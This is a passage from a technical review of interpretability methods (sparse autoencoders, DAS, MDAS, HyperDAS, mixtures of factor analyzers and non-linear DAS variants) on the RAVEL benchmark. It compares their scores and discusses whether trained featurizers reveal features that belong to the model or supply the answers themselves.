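DAS scores highest in every row. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since DAS is the only method tested that learns its features from the task. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer because both use the same kind of mask. Averaged over layers, neurons score 1 to 4 points higher than SAE features in all six rows.

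At the best layer in Gemma-2, SAE features score 72 on continent, compared with 71 for neurons, and 59 on language, compared with 58. These leads are too small to mean much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public competition that used MIB, lists 1,000 test examples for RAVEL. With that many examples, an accuracy near 70 has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

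The last column shows the results of replacing the whole vector, which does not separate attributes at all. At its best layer, this still does slightly better than SAE features on country in Gemma-2 and equally well on language in Llama-3.1. SAE features are clearly ahead only on continent, by 10 points in both models.

Information lost in reconstruction partly explains the results for GPT-2 small, but it can't explain these, because Mueller and colleagues add back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A swap that changes no features therefore leaves the vector exactly as it was. The correction creates a smaller problem, because the part added back comes from the base city. If that part contains some of what the model knows about Paris, it will pull the answer back towards France. *SAEBench* leaves out the same correction because, in tests, it frequently lowered the Disentangle score by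 about 0.02. Regaining that much would not close the gap to DAS.

### Regions instead of directions

SAEs are not the only way to find features without labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. An SAE describes every vector as a sum of directions from one list that applies everywhere. MFA divides the space of vectors into regions and gives each region a center and a few directions of its own. The probability of a vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

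$$p(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{x}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\;W_kW_k^{\top}+\Psi\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is its center, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions (ten per region in this study) and $\Psi$ is noise. Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on 100 million vectors from general text. For the RAVEL test, they trained a mask to select among the centers and directions, just as MIB does with SAE features.

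On MIB's version of RAVEL, MFA beat PCA and SAE features in all six comparisons, by about 4 to 16 points. It also beat the mask on neurons in five of the six. DAS beat MFA on country and language, by 1 to 2 points in Llama-3.1 and 6 to 8 points in Gemma-2.

Shafran and colleagues report that MFA beats DAS on continent, by 85.7 to 84.2 in Gemma-2 and 81.6 to 81.1 in Llama-3.1, but it's safer to treat the two methods as about equal. They took the DAS scores from MIB, but the table that Mueller and colleagues published lists 85 for Gemma-2 and 83 for Llama-3.1, which would shrink MFA's lead in Gemma-2 and put DAS ahead in Llama-3.1. The MFA scores also come from MIB's validation data, so the two sets of scores may not be based on the same test pairs.

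MFA learns its regions without being told about continents or countries, and it still gets close to DAS on several tasks, so the lack of labels can't entirely explain the weakness of SAEs on RAVEL. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centers in Gemma-2, the scores barely changed, at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country. Most of the usable information was in which region a city's vector belonged to. Cities on the same continent may lie close together, which would also explain why MFA does best on continent, the attribute with the fewest values.

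### How much the mask contributes

A mask can select thousands of SAE features for one attribute. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used the *SAEBench* version of RAVEL to find the features for a city's country in three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The mask selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of active features per input. All three counts exceed the 2,304 coordinates of the Gemma-2 2B vector that these SAEs describe. A good score therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has a single "country" feature, although few of the selected features are active for any one city.

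Hoang and colleagues then removed individual features in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed. Few features had the same effect each time. The effects of the country features had more structure than those of features involved in copying or following rules, but they usually varied along several directions. Turning up one of these features therefore may not steer a model consistently.

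With so many features to choose from, a mask might succeed even if the SAE had learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the directions that the SAE adds together to rebuild the vector, another let those directions move only slightly, and a third fixed the weights that determine when each feature responds. On RAVEL, these restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

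Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current measures, including RAVEL, don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this, although calling the SAEs "random" overstates how restricted they were. Each version could still learn all the parameters that weren't frozen. The directions that could move slightly only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees.

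This result doesn't make SAEs compare better with DAS. If a mask can get a respectable score from partly random features, the test overstates how well SAEs isolate attributes, and they still score well below the DAS skyline.

### Control and discovery

Researchers disagree more about what the scores imply for SAEs than about the scores themselves. Every test here starts from a concept that researchers already know and have labels for. DAS can use those labels to find a matching feature, but it can't uncover an attribute that nobody thought to look for. An SAE produces thousands of candidate features for researchers to inspect before anyone has chosen a concept. It could therefore be useful for finding out what else a model represents, even if it works poorly for changing which country the model assigns to a city.

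The negative results don't rule out other uses for SAEs. Mueller and colleagues question their usefulness only for "known causal variables". *SAEBench* notes that tests based on labels can cover only a small part of what a model represents. It also found that a language model could describe SAE features much better than neurons or principal components, as measured by how well the descriptions predicted when each would be active.

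Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is also an author of RAVEL, the GPT-2 small study, MIB and the MFA paper, which raises a question about their independence. He was not involved in *SAEBench*, and its MDAS skyline was still well above the 0.72 that Korznikov and colleagues measured for an ordinary SAE.

The claim that SAEs discover the concepts a model uses needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence so far is unfavorable. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs whose features a language model could describe almost as well as those of ordinary SAEs, with scores of 0.87 and 0.90 respectively. Easily described features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found those concepts.

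They also trained four SAE designs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so an SAE that reconstructs its input fairly well can still miss most of the rare concepts, which matter when researchers are looking for something unexpected.

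## Higher-scoring supervised methods and whether their features belong to the model

DAS and MDAS have an advantage over sparse autoencoders on RAVEL because they train on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. A method trained this way can succeed by finding the part of the model that carries a city's continent or by supplying the continent itself. A powerful enough featurizer could identify Tokyo from the source vector, map it to "Asia" using its own weights, and change Paris's vector so that the model outputs "Asia". It could get perfect Cause and Iso scores even though the knowledge came from the featurizer. This risk is greater for more powerful methods, and several methods since 2024 have been more powerful than MDAS.

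### HyperDAS

With MDAS, a researcher picks the token to swap and trains a separate subspace for each attribute. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to do both. They tested it on Meta's Llama3-8B, whose weights stayed fixed.

The hypernetwork is a transformer that reads a description such as "the country of a city". It can also read Llama's internal vectors, from every layer, for both the base and the source prompt. It condenses all of this into one vector, which it uses twice. First, it scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving a base token alone. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it should pair "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", with "Paris". Second, it computes a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that adjusts a shared set of 128 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions:

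$$R = R'\left(I-2\,\frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}}{\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}\right)$$

The rows of $R'$ are the shared directions. The formula reflects them across the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so they keep their lengths and stay perpendicular to each other. The swap along the new directions $R$ then works as it does in DAS.

The table compares MDAS with the main version of HyperDAS and a symmetric version that must treat the base and source prompts alike when picking tokens.

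| Entity type | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | HyperDAS Cause | HyperDAS Iso | Symmetric Cause | Symmetric Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 | 47.1 | 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 82.9 |

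HyperDAS has an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. It leads on every entity type, but only by half a point on laureates, and cities and verbs account for almost four fifths of its overall lead. The verb scores aren't comparable with those from 2024, because Sun and colleagues tested only two verb attributes, the past tense and the third-person singular. A single HyperDAS trained on all five entity types scored 80.7.

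Some of the gain probably comes from choosing better tokens for the swap. MDAS could change only the last token of the entity's name, while HyperDAS changed more than one token 53% of the time. Sun and colleagues also used the city data to test a version whose hypernetwork could not use Llama's vectors while encoding the description. That version scored 76.1, compared with 82.4 for the full method and about 67 for MDAS.

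### Guarding against supplied answers

Sun and colleagues found that an early form of their method could earn a high Iso score without separating the two attributes being tested. Suppose the target attribute is latitude and the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of". A hypernetwork that reads the whole prompt can detect that the question is about the country and pass the Iso test by not intervening. When the question is about latitude, it intervenes. To prevent this, they hid the part of the base prompt that starts at the first mention of the queried attribute.

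They also restricted how the hypernetwork pairs tokens. In training it can blend several tokens, which makes the swap closer to writing an arbitrary vector into the model. A penalty discourages pairing one source token with many base tokens, and at test time each token can be paired with only one other. Without the penalty, the hypernetwork copied the source entity's last token into most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, it blended all the source vectors together, which worked almost perfectly in training but failed completely under the one-to-one rule.

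The symmetric version of HyperDAS must read an attribute from one position in the source prompt and write it to the same position in the base prompt, as a method should if the attribute is stored in a particular place. The main version doesn't do this. For cities with three-token names, it usually reads from the last token of the source city and writes to the second-to-last token of the base city. Requiring symmetry lowers the average score to 76.9, barely above MDAS. Almost all of this loss comes from verbs and occupations, and on cities the symmetric version does slightly better. The evidence that HyperDAS locates attributes better than MDAS is therefore reasonably good for cities but weak for verbs, where its lead is largest.

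The formula for $R$ raises another doubt, which Sun and colleagues don't discuss. A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ unchanged. Any two subspaces made from the same $R'$ must therefore share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions, so the features for country and latitude are nearly identical. The method can separate the two attributes only through the remaining one or two dimensions or through its choice of tokens. Since $\mathbf{v}$ also depends on the two prompts, the hypernetwork can choose a different direction for each pair of cities, which is closer to steering the model than to finding one fixed "country" feature.

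Memorization can also make this test easier, because the training data include every entity in RAVEL and only the prompts are new at test time, as in the Context setting.

### Non-linear versions of DAS

The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe received entries from one team for the part that includes RAVEL. The team submitted two variants of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network. These are the average accuracies over layers on Llama-3.1 8B, with the random subspace that Muratore and Mathis tested as a floor:

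| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS with a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

These are large gains. DAS scores 7 points above the random subspace on both country and language, while the tanh variant scores 19 points above it on country and 16 on language. But Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear featurizers can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. They ask for more controls to show that the variable comes from the model, not the featurizer.

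Two details make the concern somewhat less pressing here. The small network adds a lot of flexibility but doesn't improve accuracy on RAVEL, whereas a method that succeeded through flexibility alone should improve with more of it. Arad and colleagues also note that the small network is used only during training. If the final featurizer is an ordinary rotation, the test uses a linear swap, and the non-linear part only helped to find the rotation. They don't say whether this also holds for the tanh variant.

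### What a flexible enough map can do

The warning rests on a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The proof concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. In this theory, a simple algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers need a map from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables, and the theory doesn't require this map to be linear. The paper proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs give the network different internal vectors, and that some internal vector exists for every possible output.

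These assumptions are enough because an unrestricted map can identify a city from its unique vector. It can then put the city's continent, country and language in separate coordinates, however the model uses them. After a swap, the inverse map can return a vector that produces the required answer, so the model contributes only a unique label for each input and a way to produce each output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using a task in which a model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and must name Mary as the recipient. With non-linear maps, interventions worked 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also worked on small trained models that couldn't do the task. Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the map provides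 information that accuracy alone doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues say the problem does not arise for linear maps. MDAS finds a linear subspace, so the proof doesn't undermine its scores. But MDAS assumes that models store information linearly, and some concepts appear to be stored in other ways. MDAS would miss an attribute stored non-linearly, and a low score would then reflect the method's limits more than the model's. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

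A linear method can still overfit. An MDAS feature with 2,048 dimensions in Llama2-7B has more than eight million adjustable parameters, enough to fit some peculiarities of the training cities. In HyperDAS, each swap is linear, but a non-linear network chooses the subspace after processing both prompts, so it's unclear whether the reassurance about linear maps applies.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

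Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had argued earlier, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that swapping even a single linear direction can produce the right answer by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", which the model doesn't normally use.

Their toy example has one input, $x$, and three hidden neurons with the values $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it always equals $x$. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

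Suppose a researcher swaps the direction that combines the first two neurons equally, with $x=5$ in the source and $x=1$ in the base. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the third neuron, which normally carries the information, hasn't changed. The swap combines parts of the source and base vectors into one that no input could produce.

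Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several people who had worked on DAS and RAVEL, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first objected to how Makelov and colleagues identify illusions. That test splits a direction into a part that affects the next layer through its weights and a part that doesn't. It classifies the direction as illusory if swapping only the first part has a much smaller effect than swapping the whole direction. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third neuron alone, which everyone agrees is the correct explanation of the toy network. The full swap gives an output of 5, but swapping only the first part gives 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies the neuron as illusory.

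Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, the swaps that Makelov and colleagues made in the layers at issue produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model answers 91.6% of these questions correctly. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They consider the underlying phenomenon a normal part of network geometry that interpretability methods should be able to discover.

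The reply shows that the test for illusions is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a successful swap must use the model's normal pathway. Makelov and colleagues (joined by Geiger for the version published in 2024) don't reject subspace swaps, but they ask for additional evidence that a subspace is faithful. RAVEL's scores can't provide that evidence, because a swap that worked through a dormant pathway and changed only the continent would score well on both Cause and Iso.

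### Behind the average score

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an MDAS feature for language on Llama-3.1 8B and found that its swaps worked only 14.3% of the time on held-out data. They then tested every pair in a sample of city prompts and linked two prompts if the swap worked in both directions. Only about 10% of pairs were linked, but two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, were densely linked, and swaps within them worked about 98% of the time. Swaps between different languages mostly failed.

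Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated the feature by collapsing it into a few coarse language groups. A simpler possibility is that the feature has almost no effect, like the MDAS features for verbs in 2024. Cities within a group share a language, so a feature that changes nothing would pass every test there and produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often a failed swap left the original answer in place. The result may also be specific to this training run, since the city features that Sun and colleagues trained with MDAS on a closely related model had an average Cause score of 55.8.

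In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues showed that steering a feature found for one concept often changes other concepts too. When they turned up two autoencoder features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Yet on average, a feature's effect on its own concept was only 0.25 to 0.84 times the sum of its effects on all the other concepts.

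Two features can therefore occupy separate parts of a model's internal space without having separate effects. This weakens one argument for HyperDAS. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $\mathbf{v}$ cluster by attribute and suggest that this may explain how the method separates attributes. The Iso score is better evidence because it measures the model's output, although it covers only one swapped attribute at a time.

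Muratore and Mathis changed the source of the training labels instead. In their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), a researcher lists the possible answers and writes a rule for which answer a swap should produce. The training target is the model's own probabilities for those answers, not the correct answer from a dataset. On RAVEL, the rule uses the source city's probabilities if the prompt asks about the target attribute, and the base city's otherwise.

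PSI scored below DAS on all three attributes in both models. Its averages on Llama-3.1 were 64 for continent, 54 for country and 60 for language, only 2 to 4 points above a random subspace. Muratore and Mathis attribute the low scores to unclear targets. The list combines all the continents, countries and languages, and the model ranked the correct continent first on only 43.8% of prompts.

PSI did better on school science questions, which also provided a useful test of whether a feature belongs to the model. If the model gets the source question wrong, a faithful swap should carry over the wrong answer. PSI did this on 85.9% of such pairs, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. A featurizer that supplied correct answers from its own weights would do badly on this test. RAVEL currently can't include this test because researchers first remove the facts the model gets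 wrong.

### Controls

Held-out entities are the most direct check against memorization, and RAVEL has included them from the start. In the 2024 comparison, MDAS scored only 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new prompts, so most of its performance carries over. HyperDAS has no comparable result in its main test. Another check would adapt Hewitt and Liang's method for probes by assigning each city a random continent and training MDAS to swap those continents. None of the studies covered here ran this check on RAVEL.

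Muratore and Mathis ran random subspaces on RAVEL as a baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues ran partly random autoencoders. Neither baseline shows whether a trained featurizer is supplying the answers. A researcher could test this by training the same featurizer on a language model with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with their sentence-completion task. If MDAS, HyperDAS or the tanh variant could make such a model answer "Asia" for Tokyo, the knowledge would have to come from the featurizer. None of these studies ran this test on RAVEL, which would need some adaptation because an untrained model has no correct answers to preserve.

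Many methods already limit a featurizer's power, but the limits differ, which makes the scores hard to compare. HyperDAS uses 128 dimensions but can select among tokens, while the MDAS baseline uses a fixed token. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same tokens and dimensions and test them on the same unseen entities. Muratore and Mathis did match their method's number of dimensions to that of DAS, and their method scored lower on RAVEL.
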